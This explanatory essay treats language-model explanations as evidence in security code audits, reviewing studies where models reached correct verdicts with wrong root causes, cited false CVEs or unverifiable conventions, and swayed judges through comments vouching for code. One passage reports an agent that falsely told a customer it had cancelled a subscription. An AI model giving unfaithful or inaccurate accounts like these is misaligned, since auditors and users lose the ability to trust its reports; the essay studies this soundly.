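# Step-by-step explanations from language models as evidence about security findings in code audits

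## What a security finding contains and what transparency would require

A code audit is a systematic review of a program's source code for security flaws. Auditors read the code and run tools such as static analysers, which look for dangerous patterns in the code without executing it, and fuzzers, which run the program on huge numbers of inputs to see if any make it fail. Large language models now also do some of this work. Given a function, a model labels it vulnerable or safe, points to a place in the code, and usually adds an explanation. Sometimes it also provides an input or a small program that is supposed to trigger the flaw. Together, these outputs make up a finding, which someone then has to evaluate.

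A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make software do something its owners do not want, such as reveal a password or crash. Newcomers often confuse two kinds of label used for vulnerabilities, both from the American non-profit MITRE. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one flaw in one product, while a CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number identifies a type of mistake. The University of Bamberg's *Weaknesses* explains that thousands of products from unrelated vendors can share the same type of mistake. MITRE launched the CVE list in 1999 and the CWE list in 2006. According to MITRE's *History*, the organisation's early groupings of CVE entries were too rough to describe what code-assessment tools do. The CWE list now holds nearly 1,000 types.

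### What an auditor has to decide

One of those types, number 125, is the out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads memory before the beginning or past the end of a buffer. MITRE's *CWE-125* illustrates it with a short C function that takes an array, its length and an index, and returns the value at that index. The function checks `index < len` before reading but doesn't check that the index is at least zero, so a caller who passes −1 gets whatever is in memory just before the array. That may be harmless, or it may be a cryptographic key. The Heartbleed bug, a flaw of the same family, was so serious because it could expose such keys.

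Suppose a model flags this function. The auditor first has to decide whether the problem is real, and here it is. The auditor then needs the root cause, which includes both the operation that goes wrong (here, the array read) and the missing condition that would have prevented it (here, a lower limit on the index). A CWE label alone does not give the root cause. MITRE notes that an out-of-bounds read typically follows a separate mistake, such as miscalculating the index, and the repair may belong there.

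A security finding also involves reachability, which here means whether an attacker can choose the index. Determining this requires reading the code that calls the function. If every caller passes a constant, the flaw is real but no outsider can exploit it.

The last decision concerns the repair, because a correct account of the missing condition can still leave a developer with an incomplete fix. MITRE's remedy adds `index >= 0` to the condition. When the check fails, however, the function as MITRE prints it reports the error by printing `array[index]`, which reads the element the check has just rejected. If a developer adds only the lower limit, an index of −1 fails the check and the error branch still reads that element.

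Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, describe the same work as a pipeline in which detection finds a candidate flaw, analysis explains why and how someone could exploit it, and verification tests that understanding with an exploit example or a patch. They hold that neither an exploit nor a patch can be valid if it rests on the wrong root cause. This is nearly right for patches but seems too strong for exploit examples, because someone can write an input that crashes a program and still misunderstand why it crashes. The crash also doesn't identify the original mistake. MITRE warns that run-time memory checkers, which catch a bad read as it happens, report the error condition but not the mistake that led to it.

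### The materials, and who lets the auditor see them

An auditor may receive up to five kinds of material with a verdict. They come from different sources, so the auditor can check them against different things.

| Material | Where it comes from | What an auditor can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The model, writing for the reader | The code |
| Reasoning trace | The model, working towards its answer | The code, and experiments on the model |
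| Provider's summary of the trace | Software at the provider, often a second model | The trace, if the provider releases it |
| Tool log | The software that runs the model's searches and tests | A second run of the same commands |
| Exploit example | The model | Execution against the real program |

The tool log matters because it shows what a tool returned separately from what the model says about it. *Thinking Mode*, documentation from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, includes a sample session about the weather that lists the trace, the tool output and the final answer separately. The trace records a plan to look up the date and then call a weather function. The user's own program runs that function, which returns "Cloudy 7~13°C". The final answer repeats this, converts it to Fahrenheit and recommends a light jacket. Because the function's output is on its own line, a reader can see that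 the function didn't return the jacket recommendation. The same separation matters when a model writes that it ran the test suite and found a crash. If the auditor's own software ran the commands, the auditor has a record that doesn't depend on the model's account.

The largest American laboratories withhold their models' reasoning traces. Anthropic's *Thinking*, documentation for its Claude models as of November 2026, states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users can get only a summary written by a different model, and on the newer Claude models they have to request it. The response also includes the full trace in encrypted form, which users can send back in a later turn but cannot read. Anthropic says that the summary preserves the key ideas of the original, which may well be true, but an auditor cannot check.

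OpenAI has a similar policy. Its guide for the GPT-6 generation, also from November 2026, states that reasoning items stay opaque and that the API does not return their text. An earlier version of the guide, *Reasoning models* from June 2026, offers a summary on request. Google lets users of its Gemini models switch on "thought summaries" but does not output the full thoughts, although it charges for them.

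Other providers show more of their models' reasoning. DeepSeek returns the chain of thought in a field beside the answer, and according to an earlier DeepSeek guide, users may view it, display it and train other models on it. Two of Mistral's models return a full block of thinking before the answer when the user sets reasoning effort to high. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss also gives full access to its reasoning, according to a contributor to the company's developer forum in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models replaced this with a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

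An auditor who uses a hosted Claude, GPT or Gemini model reads, at best, one model's summary of another model's trace. If the summary and the explanation disagree, either could be wrong. Asking the model to write out its private reasoning in the answer does not solve this problem. Anthropic warns that several of its current models may refuse such requests, and a model that complied would be writing another explanation for a reader, which might not match the hidden trace.

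### Correct, faithful, useful

It is tempting to ask whether an explanation is "good" and leave it there. That question runs together three properties that can come apart.

An explanation is *correct* if its claims about the code, including its claim about the root cause, are true. It is *faithful* if it reports what actually led the model to its verdict, whether or not that was a good reason. It is *useful* if it improves an auditor's decisions. Correctness depends on the explanation and the code, and faithfulness depends on the explanation and the model. Usefulness also depends on what the auditor already knew and what they do next.

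MITRE's array function is small enough to show each property without the other two. The following cases are invented.

- **Correct only.** A comment above the function reads "unsafe, fix later", and the comment is what moves the model to answer "vulnerable". Its explanation never mentions the comment. It states that the check has no lower limit, which is true. The developer adds the lower limit, leaves the error branch alone, and ships a function that still reads out of bounds.
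- **Faithful only.** The model misreads `<` as `<=` and answers "vulnerable" for that reason. It reports exactly this: the check accepts an index equal to the length. The auditor looks, sees that the check rejects that index, and closes the finding as a mistake. The missing lower limit stays in the code.
- **Useful only.** The comment again produces the verdict, and this time the explanation asserts that the function does not check the index at all. That is false, and it is also not why the model answered as it did. But the auditor goes to the line, finds a check, wonders what the check covers, and thinks of negative numbers.

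The last case depends on luck and a good auditor, so it doesn't justify buying a tool. Controlled studies are needed to find out whether explanations help people on average. But the case does show why a helpful outcome is weak evidence that an explanation was true.

Researchers on explainable AI use slightly different categories. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) separates faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation seems or how closely it resembles human reasoning, and from *actionability*, which is its ability to help people make informed decisions and act on them. Actionability is close to usefulness as defined here. Plausibility is different, and it is a hazard for auditors because a false explanation in fluent security vocabulary seems convincing. The paper also notes that a model can be wrong and still explain faithfully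 how it went wrong, as in the misread comparison above.

### A right verdict about the wrong line

In the real case that opens their paper, Lu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model now several releases old, a C function called `get_conn_text`. The function turns the address of a network connection into readable text. The model correctly answered that the function is vulnerable, which would get full marks on a benchmark that scores only the verdict.

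The explanation was wrong about the flaw's location and cause, which a developer needs to know. The flaw is an out-of-bounds read in the branch that handles local Unix connections, at a call to `strncpy`, which copies text up to a stated number of characters. The model instead attributed the flaw to a later call to `sprintf`, which writes formatted text into a buffer, on the ground that it writes without checking bounds. It described `strncpy` as a partial protection against overflow and called its use "good practice".

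Lu and colleagues print the calls without their full arguments, but the general behaviour of `strncpy` suggests why someone might praise the faulty line. Programmers often recommend `strncpy` because its limit can stop a copy from *writing* past the end of the destination. That limit does not protect the source. `strncpy` stops early only if it meets the zero byte that marks the end of a string in C. If the source has no such byte and is shorter than the limit, the copy carries on *reading* into whatever memory comes next. The model's remark about overflow could therefore be a fair statement about writing, but the flaw was in the reading. As advice about that line, the praise was a false assurance because it presented a dangerous operation as a safeguard.

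A developer who relies on this report would probably replace `sprintf` with a version that limits how much it writes, and leave `strncpy` alone because the report praises it. The change to `sprintf` might be sensible tidying, but it would not fix the out-of-bounds read. Worse, the team would have closed the ticket for a function that was rightly flagged, and would have less reason to look at it again. A verdict with no explanation might have served them better, because someone would then have read the whole function.

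One example cannot show how often this happens. Lu and colleagues measured it on ten other models and found that 30.3% of correct verdicts were based on the wrong root cause.

The explanation in the example is incorrect because it names a root cause other than the known one. That does not establish that the model failed to really understand the code and made up a reason afterwards. The model may have reached its verdict by judging `sprintf` dangerous, in which case the explanation was faithful and the judgement was bad. Or fixed-size buffers and old string functions may have resembled vulnerable code from its training, and the talk of `sprintf` came later. Possibly, something in the model even responded to the `strncpy` call and the explanation omitted it. All three possibilities would produce the same text. Lu and colleagues grade what they call "reasoning" by comparing the root cause a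 model writes down with the known one, but telling these possibilities apart requires experiments on the model.

### An argument or a report

Everything now turns on what the auditor wants the explanation for.

One way to use the explanation is as an argument, made up of claims that a certain line reads memory, that a certain check is missing, and that a certain input reaches that line. An auditor can check each claim against the code. If the array function has no lower limit, that is true whether the model noticed it, guessed it or repeated a comment. The auditor doesn't need a view about the model to verify the claims, just as a reader can check a proof without knowing how its author found it.

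An auditor can also use the explanation as evidence about the model. If the model gave sound reasons for this verdict, the auditor may infer that it attended to the right things and that its other verdicts deserve some trust. That inference requires the explanation to be faithful to how the model reached the verdict, as well as correct. If a comment in the code produced the verdict, the auditor can't tell from a sound explanation whether the model will catch the same flaw in a function without the comment.

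Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend the first use, in which people treat explanations as arguments to evaluate critically, and they doubt that models have any access to the processes behind their own outputs. But they also say that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". These two positions are in tension for code audits, and the first is better. Once an auditor has confirmed that a check is missing, adding it is just as safe even if the model found the problem for a bad reason. The second position is persuasive when the reader cannot or does not verify the finding.

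Auditors often do not check everything. If a model gives the verdict "safe" and explains that every path to the read first tests the length, verifying that argument means going through every path, which is most of the labour the model was supposed to save. An auditor with two hundred such verdicts will check a few and trust the rest, treating the explanations as reports of how carefully the model examined the code.

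The two uses therefore require different kinds of transparency. An explanation used as an argument needs exact locations, stated conditions and, where possible, an input that someone can run. A provider can supply all of these without publishing the trace. An explanation used as a report on the model needs evidence that the stated reasons led to the verdict. Publishing raw traces would help researchers look for that evidence, but a model also writes the trace, which can omit those reasons just as an explanation can.

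## Comparing the explanation with the known root cause

Researchers measure how often explanations are sound arguments about the code by testing models on vulnerabilities that developers have already diagnosed and fixed. They write down the root cause of each vulnerability, show a model the code from before the fix, and compare the model's explanation with the recorded cause.

The published results disagree widely. Lu and colleagues found that 30.3% of correct verdicts came with the wrong root cause, whereas Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, gave the explanations of a small, cheap model an average of 1.942 points out of 2. Both teams drew on ReposVul, a public collection of repaired vulnerabilities, so the choice of functions and the grading rules probably explain more of the gap than the origin of the code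 does.

### Writing the answer key

A patch shows only what developers changed, which may not be enough to identify the true cause of a vulnerability. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `enl_ipc_get`, a C function that assembles a message from small pieces. The fix changes the type of one variable, `len`, from `unsigned short` to `size_t`, but the changed line doesn't show why the old type was unsafe. An `unsigned short` cannot count past 64 kilobytes. When a message grows longer than that, the count wraps round to a small number, the program sets aside too little memory, and the next copy writes past the end of it.

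Comparing an explanation with the known root cause requires someone to write that cause out in words. In *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?*, Ullah, Han and colleagues did this by hand for SecLLMHolmes, an early test of this kind. Three security experts each wrote 100-word reasons for 48 of the 228 code samples and compared them. They agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and the first author then wrote the other 180 alone. This process is slow, and most of the reference reasons depend on one person's judgment.

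Lu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to state the root cause of each of 5,078 CVEs. They gave it the public description, the weakness type, the bug report with any screenshots, the commit message, the code changes and the reviewers' discussion. GPT-5 marked 94 cases as unresolved because the evidence was thin or conflicting. Two of the researchers reviewed these, resolved 14 and dropped the other 80. They also picked 100 of the resolved cases at random, worked out the causes without seeing GPT-5's answers, and agreed with GPT-5 on all 100.

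It sounds circular to let a model write the answer key for a test of models. But the test itself uses only the 114 CVEs that people had diagnosed, which are the 100 random cases and the 14 settled ones. Each supplies a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which makes 228 samples. (That this equals the number in SecLLMHolmes is a coincidence.)

The last step is to decide whether the model's explanation and the known root cause describe the same flaw. Ullah and colleagues took a majority vote of three methods: a count of shared words and phrases, a numerical measure of similarity between the texts, and a yes-or-no answer from GPT-4. The word count looks doubtful. One of their programs replaces special characters in a user's text with longer codes. It reserves four bytes for each character, but an ampersand becomes five bytes. Google's codechat-bison correctly answered that the program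 was vulnerable, but wrongly explained that the code never checks the length of the input. The code checks it on the line after it reserves the memory. The wrong explanation and the right one would both mention a buffer, an input string, its length and an overflow, so counting shared words can't do much to separate them. Li's team and Lu's team both used only a model judge, with no word count.

### When a right verdict counts as a miss

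Lu and colleagues score the verdict and the explanation together.

| Code | Verdict | Explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Names the known cause | Correct detection |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Names a different cause | Miss |
| Vulnerable | Safe | Makes no difference | Miss |
| Repaired | Safe | Makes no difference | Correct clearance |
| Repaired | Vulnerable | Still reports the repaired flaw | False positive |
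| Repaired | Vulnerable | Recognises the repair, or raises another concern | Correct clearance |

The second row covers the `get_conn_text` report, and scoring that as a miss seems right.

The last row is more generous because a repaired function may still contain some other problem, and Lu's team did not want to penalise a model for noticing it. But if a model makes the same complaint about `sprintf` in both versions of `get_conn_text`, the rule counts it as a miss before the repair and a correct clearance after it. The rule also doesn't require anyone to check whether the other concern is real, which an auditor would have to do. The practical effect is probably small, because the researchers found only 14 such cases among the 400 explanations they read by hand.

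The study tested ten models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model received all 228 samples under two prompts, for 4,560 answers in total. The basic prompt contained the function and related code from the same project. The guided prompt also named the weakness type and asked whether the function had a flaw of that type.

With the basic prompt, the models reached 1,172 correct verdicts, and GPT-5, acting as the model judge, found mismatched explanations for 406 of them (34.6%). With the guided prompt, it found mismatched explanations for 319 of 1,222 correct verdicts (26.1%). The combined total is 725 of 2,394, which is the headline figure of 30.3%. The guided figure is less relevant to an audit, where nobody knows the right weakness type in advance.

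The 30.3% must cover both correct alarms, meaning verdicts of "vulnerable", and correct verdicts of "safe" on repaired code. With 114 vulnerable functions and ten models, each prompt could produce at most 1,140 correct alarms, and both denominators are larger than that. If all the mismatches came from vulnerable functions, then at least 36% of the correct alarms with the basic prompt (406 of at most 1,140) named the wrong cause. Lu's team doesn't report how the mismatches split between vulnerable and repaired functions, so the 36% depends on that assumption.

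The verdicts were also weak. The models were correct in 1,172 of 2,280 answers (51%) with the basic prompt and in 54% with the guided prompt. Half the samples were vulnerable, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Many of the correct verdicts must have been lucky, and it isn't surprising when a lucky verdict comes with a bad reason.

An auditor doesn't know which verdicts are correct, so the mismatch rate across all explanations is closer to what someone reading these models' reports unsorted would have faced. The judge found mismatches in 2,846 of the 4,560 explanations, or 62%. By subtraction, 2,121 of the 2,166 wrong verdicts came with a mismatched explanation. For out-of-bounds reads, the type in MITRE's array example, the mismatch rate was 64% with the basic prompt and still 58% when the prompt named the type.

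Two of the researchers checked 200 explanations that the judge, GPT-5, had called matches and 200 that it had called mismatches. They overturned 1.5% of the matches and 9% of the mismatches, so the judge was somewhat too harsh. If the same error rates hold among correct verdicts, about 65 of the 725 mismatches should have counted as matches and about 25 of the matches as mismatches. The share of mismatches would then fall only from 30.3% to roughly 29%, so the judge's errors would explain little of it.

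Lu's team scored each model by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of flaws found and is low if either is low. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 60–65% on verdicts alone, but between 29% and 50% when the cause also had to match. The most extreme case was Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions with the basic prompt but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%.

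### What the wrong explanations get wrong

While reading the 400 explanations, Lu and colleagues sorted the failures into twelve types under four headings.

| Heading | Failure types |
|---|---|
| Focus | Analysing code that has nothing to do with the flaw |
| Code comprehension | Losing track of where data goes; misjudging which paths can run; misreading the logic inside a function; misreading how functions or outside systems interact |
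| Logic | Leaving out evidence against the conclusion; taking a surface feature for the cause; assuming something untrue about inputs, libraries or the environment; self-contradiction |
| Text generation | Inventing code that isn't there; constructing a far-fetched attack; padding with generic remarks |

They then had GPT-5 sort all 2,846 mismatches. Its labels agreed fairly well but not perfectly with the human ones (a kappa of 0.72), so the counts are approximate. Comprehension and logic errors were the most common for every model. DeepSeek-V3 left out contrary evidence, such as an existing check, 109 times, and Claude Sonnet 4 misread the logic inside a function 66 times. Invented code was less common, and Grok 4 had 21 cases.

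Explanations are hard to vet quickly. A text search for the variable or function will expose invented code, but the more common failures cite real lines and describe them plausibly while omitting the check that would refute the claim. To catch those, an auditor has to look for what the explanation leaves out. A model that misreads a branch early on may also use the misreading as a premise several sentences later, in a step that can itself be logical.

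### Newer models

All ten models were more than a year old by late 2026. Lu and colleagues also ran a brief, exploratory trial of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can search a project's files themselves. With the basic prompt, the agents reached reasoning F1 scores of 78.48% and 81.40%.

These scores may not be comparable with the earlier 29–50%, so they don't show that the problem is nearly gone. The researchers don't name the functions they used for this trial. Their other late experiments, which test their own training method, DAGVUL, use 114 samples from SVEN, a different public collection. That is half as many as in the main study, and the samples look easier. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 53.9% on them with a simple prompt, which is better than Grok 4 did on the main set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 69.6% without any agent tools. If the agents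 also worked on the SVEN samples, the fair comparison is between roughly 70% and roughly 80%. That would be a real gain, though nobody could say how much of it came from better models and how much from access to the whole project.

Recent models look much worse in a manual audit from October 2026. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) gave four of them 64 pairs of functions from SVEN. One version in each pair had a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Two security experts read every answer.

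| Model | Correct verdicts | Right weakness type | Answers citing outside facts | Answers with unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 16% | 2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 13% | 0% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 3% | 0% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 13% | 44% | 34% |

Hu and colleagues write in their abstract that approximately 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but their results don't support this. The nearest figure in the body of the paper is that 55–61% of the outside facts that models cited, such as CVE numbers, were wrong. The results table gives this rate only for Claude Sonnet 5, at 61%, because the other three models cited outside facts too rarely for the researchers to calculate one. So the 60% appears to describe the outside facts that one model cited, and nothing in the table ties it to correct verdicts. If each of Sonnet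 5's answers that cited outside facts cited just one, about 27% of all its answers included a false one. The researchers also report that models flagged both versions in up to 80% of pairs, but the highest figure in the table is 58%.

The weakness-type column is more worrying than the disputed 60%. GPT-5.5 flagged 49% of the repaired functions, so it got 51% of those right. To reach 60% overall, it must have flagged about 69% of the vulnerable functions, but it named the right type for only 16% of them. On those numbers, roughly three in four of its alarms on vulnerable functions were about something other than a use-after-free.

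Even so, a wrong type is weaker evidence of a bad explanation than a wrong root cause. Programs often release memory too early because two threads interfere with each other or because the program miscounts how many of its parts still need an object. A model that reports the interference or the miscount might have the cause right and the label wrong. When Sonnet 5 flagged both versions of a Linux kernel function and cited CVE-2019-6974, Hu and colleagues counted the citation as false because that CVE is a reference-counting defect and "not a UAF" (use-after-free). But a reference-counting defect can cause a use-after-free, so their reason doesn't settle whether the citation was wrong.

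Their example of an unverifiable claim is more convincing. Sonnet 5 declared another kernel function, `disk_seqf_stop`, safe on the grounds that the kernel by convention always calls it with a valid argument. Nothing in the code given to the model showed this, so an auditor who accepted the answer would be relying on the model's own claim about the convention.

### Nearly full marks

Lira and colleagues reported almost the opposite in April 2026. They asked four low-cost models to explain what was wrong with 251 vulnerable functions in C, C++ and Python. One practitioner graded the 986 usable explanations for correctness and comprehensiveness, each from 0 to 2. Full marks for correctness required the right vulnerability type, location and root cause. Full marks for comprehensiveness also required a way to exploit the flaw or a suggested repair.

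Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.956 for correctness and 1.928 for comprehensiveness, giving a combined score of 1.942. It earned full marks on both for 235 of the 251 functions. The weakest model, GPT-4.1 Mini, scored zero for correctness on only 17 functions. Across the four models, 94% of the explanations got full marks for correctness.

GPT-4.1 Mini called only 75.6% of the vulnerable functions vulnerable when it saw them without surrounding code, as it did in the graded sample. Yet 229 of its 251 graded explanations (91%) earned full marks for correctness. These figures are hard to reconcile, because an explanation of why a function is safe should not earn full marks for identifying its flaw. Perhaps the sample happened to avoid most of the functions the model missed, the model sometimes described the flaw and then gave the wrong verdict, or the grader was generous. There was only one grader,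 so no measure of agreement can help decide among these possibilities.

The design also leaves out repaired functions, as Lira and colleagues acknowledge. Haiku flagged 97.6% of the functions it saw, which is impressive if it would have cleared the repaired versions, but much less so if it flags nearly everything. Flagging a function would not be enough for its explanation to score well, since the model still has to name the type and location of the flaw. But an auditor also needs to know how the model explains functions that have no flaw, and this study includes none.

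Memorisation may also have improved the results. The vulnerabilities in ReposVul are public, with descriptions and patches, and the researchers could not rule out that they were in the models' training data. A model that has memorised the published description of a flaw can give its root cause without analysing the code. However, the same concern applies to Lu's and Hu's models, and their results were far lower.

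### Did missing context make models look worse?

Li and colleagues argue that many low scores are the fault of the test. As part of their evidence, they cite GPT-4o's response to the repaired version of `enl_ipc_get`, which they supplied without the functions it calls. The model warned that `erealloc`, which requests more memory, might fail and return a null pointer that the next line would then use. The standard C function `realloc` does behave like that, but this project's `erealloc` stops the whole program when it runs out of memory, so the next line never runs. The warning was wrong but reasonable given the excerpt, and a human expert with the same code could not have known about the difference.

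GPT-4o correctly called the vulnerable version vulnerable but did not mention the actual flaw. This time it said that an incoming message might be shorter than the twelve bytes the function reads. According to Li's team, the rest of the program guarantees that length. A test that scored only verdicts would still credit the model with finding the flaw.

CORRECT is a test that gives a model related code, such as called functions and type definitions, and then has GPT-4o judge whether the model's explanation identifies the known flaw. The researchers checked 99 of GPT-4o's judgments and found that 91 were right. They tested 13 models on 400 pairs. When the models saw single functions and were scored only on their verdicts, most got between 50% and 55% right. Under CORRECT, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 67% right, even though its explanation also had to be right.

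Not all of that improvement can be credited to context. Li's team chose the related code by tracing outwards from the lines involved in the known flaw, marked the relevant statements with a comment, and described the weakness type in the prompt. An auditor of new code couldn't do any of this without having already found the flaw. The scoring changed at the same time, so that an alarm on repaired code no longer counted against a model if its explanation concerned something other than the known flaw. Li and colleagues make a good case that grading a model on an isolated function can be unfair, but they don't show that an auditor who pastes in more code will get 67%.

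Missing context cannot explain the results of Lu and colleagues either. Their basic prompt included callers, called functions, type definitions and global variables, but the models still got only 51% of verdicts right.

Lira and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict the argument. When they added the called functions to the prompt, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 54.0% on the 237 functions they could test both ways. They suggest that the extra code acts as noise. But all their functions were vulnerable, so accuracy was just the share that the model flagged. That share falls whenever extra code makes the model less likely to flag functions, even in cases like `erealloc` where the change is justified. A test would have to include repaired functions to show whether the extra code acted as noise or gave the model good reason to flag fewer functions.

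### How the same explanation earns different grades

| Study | Code | What the model saw | Who compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and colleagues | 48 hand-written programs, half repaired | The program and the weakness type | Two similarity measures and GPT-4 | Wrong reason behind 6% of correct answers |
| Li and colleagues | 400 real pairs | The function, selected context and the weakness type | GPT-4o | Best model 67% accurate |
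| Lu and colleagues | 114 real pairs | The function and context, with the type in half the runs | GPT-5 | Wrong cause behind 30.3% of correct verdicts |
| Lira and colleagues | 251 real functions, all vulnerable | The function alone | One practitioner | Full marks for correctness in 94% of explanations |
| Hu and colleagues | 64 real pairs, one weakness type | An excerpt of the code | Two experts | Right type for 3–16% of vulnerable functions |

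The first row shows how much the choice of code matters. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) tested models from that year, which were surely no better at security than Grok 4. Yet for the five models they report in detail, only 145 of 2,386 correct answers had a wrong reason, and for GPT-4 only 14 of 626 did. The programs were short and written for the test, the easiest under 30 lines long, and the question named the weakness. On 15 real CVEs, the same models often failed, and they frequently flagged the repaired versions too. The abstract of the revised paper lists "incorrect and unfaithful reasoning" among the models' faults. "Unfaithful" here means that the reason and the answer don't fit together, which is separate from whether the reason produced the answer.

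Grading rules can matter as much. The report on `get_conn_text`, which blamed `sprintf` for an out-of-bounds read at `strncpy`, is a miss under Lu's rule. It could earn one point of two under Lira's, for the right type in the wrong place, if the grader accepts a careless write as close enough to a careless read. Li's judge would reject the report as it stands. But that judge accepts an explanation with several causes if the true one is among them, so the model could have passed by adding `strncpy` to a list of suspects. This is defensible for measuring whether a model noticed the flaw, but an auditor would have to investigate every item on the list.

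Lu's grading rule is probably the closest of these to what a developer needs, because it requires the explanation to identify the cause that the repair has to address. But the judge compares root causes and does not check the intermediate steps, so an explanation can count as a match even if it misdescribes a branch or a called function. A live audit has no known root cause to compare with, so the auditor has to check those steps against the code directly.

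## Checking the individual steps of an explanation

Even when the root cause is unknown, an auditor can compare each claim in an explanation with the code, for instance by looking up whether a function frees a pointer. The auditor can also check whether the claims agree with one another and whether the verdict follows from them. An explanation may pass these checks and still miss the flaw, because its statements can all be true and consistent without mentioning it. If a check fails, the auditor has a specific sentence to distrust.

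### What prose hides

A model can rely on an assumption in a prose explanation without stating it. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) describes two patches to Django, a web framework, that both try to print the last two digits of a year. A model judged them equivalent, reasoning that both would turn the year 476 into "76". It assumed that the first patch called Python's built-in `format`, but the file defines its own `format`, which expects a date and fails when given a number. The model never wrote that `format` was the built-in function, so a reader had no such claim to question.

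Omissions are even harder to spot. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, a model concluded that a system was "controlled" because it was operational and had dispensers. The puzzle included a rule that allowed this conclusion, but the model's step didn't cite it. A formal verifier rejected the step, while the language models acting as judges accepted it, apparently because they filled in the missing rule.

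An explanation of code may leave out a type that another file defines. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an Android audio driver that rejects any value above 16 and then uses the value to limit a loop that fills a 16-element array. The value is a 64-bit number that can be negative. Certain negative numbers pass the check, lose their upper half when the program copies them into a 32-bit variable, and become 17. A model-based filter and a human review had both overlooked this bug. An explanation could easily be right that the check exists and where it is, but wrong that it bounds the loop.

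The same researchers measured how many real bugs a model dismisses when it relies on such explanations. They took 200 warnings from conventional analysers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs, and let GPT-5.5 decide which to dismiss. Depending on the method, it dismissed 11 to 18 of the confirmed bugs. Their own system, EVIDENT, has a model write a small program around the suspicious code and leaves the decision to Frama-C, an analyser that works out every value the variables could take. With four different models, EVIDENT dismissed 78–102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the confirmed bugs. However, if the model wrongly limits an input in the small program, Frama-C can clear code that is still unsafe. EVIDENT checks for common mistakes of this kind but can't rule them all out.

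### Asking another model to check

The easiest way to check prose is to give it to a model judge. But the judge has no known answer to compare with here, unlike the judges in the root-cause studies.

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested three judges on 450 maths solutions in which people had marked every step correct. In each solution, they replaced one middle step with a plausible but illogical one. When told which step to check, the judges caught 83–95% of the errors but also rejected 10–30% of the original steps. Searching a whole solution was much harder. The judges reported an error in 88–94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40–55% of the untouched ones, and they named the right step in only 56–68% of cases.

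The judges were worst at noticing gaps. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges still gave the solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness, compared with 2.17 from GPT-4.1 when it could see what was missing. These were 2025 models working on maths, so these figures may not carry over to newer models reading code. Failing to notice gaps probably matters more in code, where one unmentioned check or type can reverse the verdict.

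Code also contains text that can mislead a model judging it. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that comments vouching for the code, claims of authority and longer variable names made judges rate programs more favourably, although the programs' behaviour was unchanged. All the judges tested were susceptible, in all five programming languages.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) proposes a panel of models because a single judge does poorly on long reasoning traces. Mittal and Arike think that combining their three judges could catch over 98% of the steps they altered, because the judges tended to miss different steps. But if any one judge can flag a step, the panel also accumulates every judge's false positives. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of judges that review the actions of AI agents, notes that voting can't catch an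 error that every sample misses. In one of its cases, the judge reviewed and approved all six steps of a log in which an agent told a customer that it had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the log.

### Turning the explanation into a record

Proof-carrying code lets users check claims about a program from a supplier they don't trust. The supplier provides a certificate with the program, and a small checker verifies the certificate, so the user has to trust only the checker. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) traces this method to work by Necula in 1997.

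Ugare and Chandra have the model fill in a form with its premises, a trace of each test and a conclusion. On 170 difficult pairs of patches, this raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, though it took nearly three times as many steps. They say that the form stops the model from skipping cases or making unsupported claims, but the remaining errors they list include functions the model didn't fully trace and library behaviour it guessed from names. The evidence the model enters in the form therefore still needs a separate check.

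Hu and colleagues built VERA (Vulnerability Explanation Reasoning Auditor) to check explanations of memory and resource flaws in C and C++. It assigns each piece of memory one of three states: null, allocated or freed. Allocating memory moves it to "allocated" and releasing it moves it to "freed". Pointers to the same memory, called aliases, share its state. A use-after-free is any access to memory in the "freed" state, a double free is a second release, and a leak is allocated memory that no pointer reaches any more.

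Their worked example is a function called `evict_entry`, which removes an item from a cache:

1. It looks up the entry `e` and stops if there isn't one.
2. It calls `cache_remove`, which takes the key out of an index but frees nothing. An outdated comment beside the call says that it removes the entry.
3. It lowers `e->refs`, a count of how many parts of the program still use the entry.
4. If the count reaches zero, it frees `e->name` and `e`.
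5. It then writes a log message that includes `e->name`.

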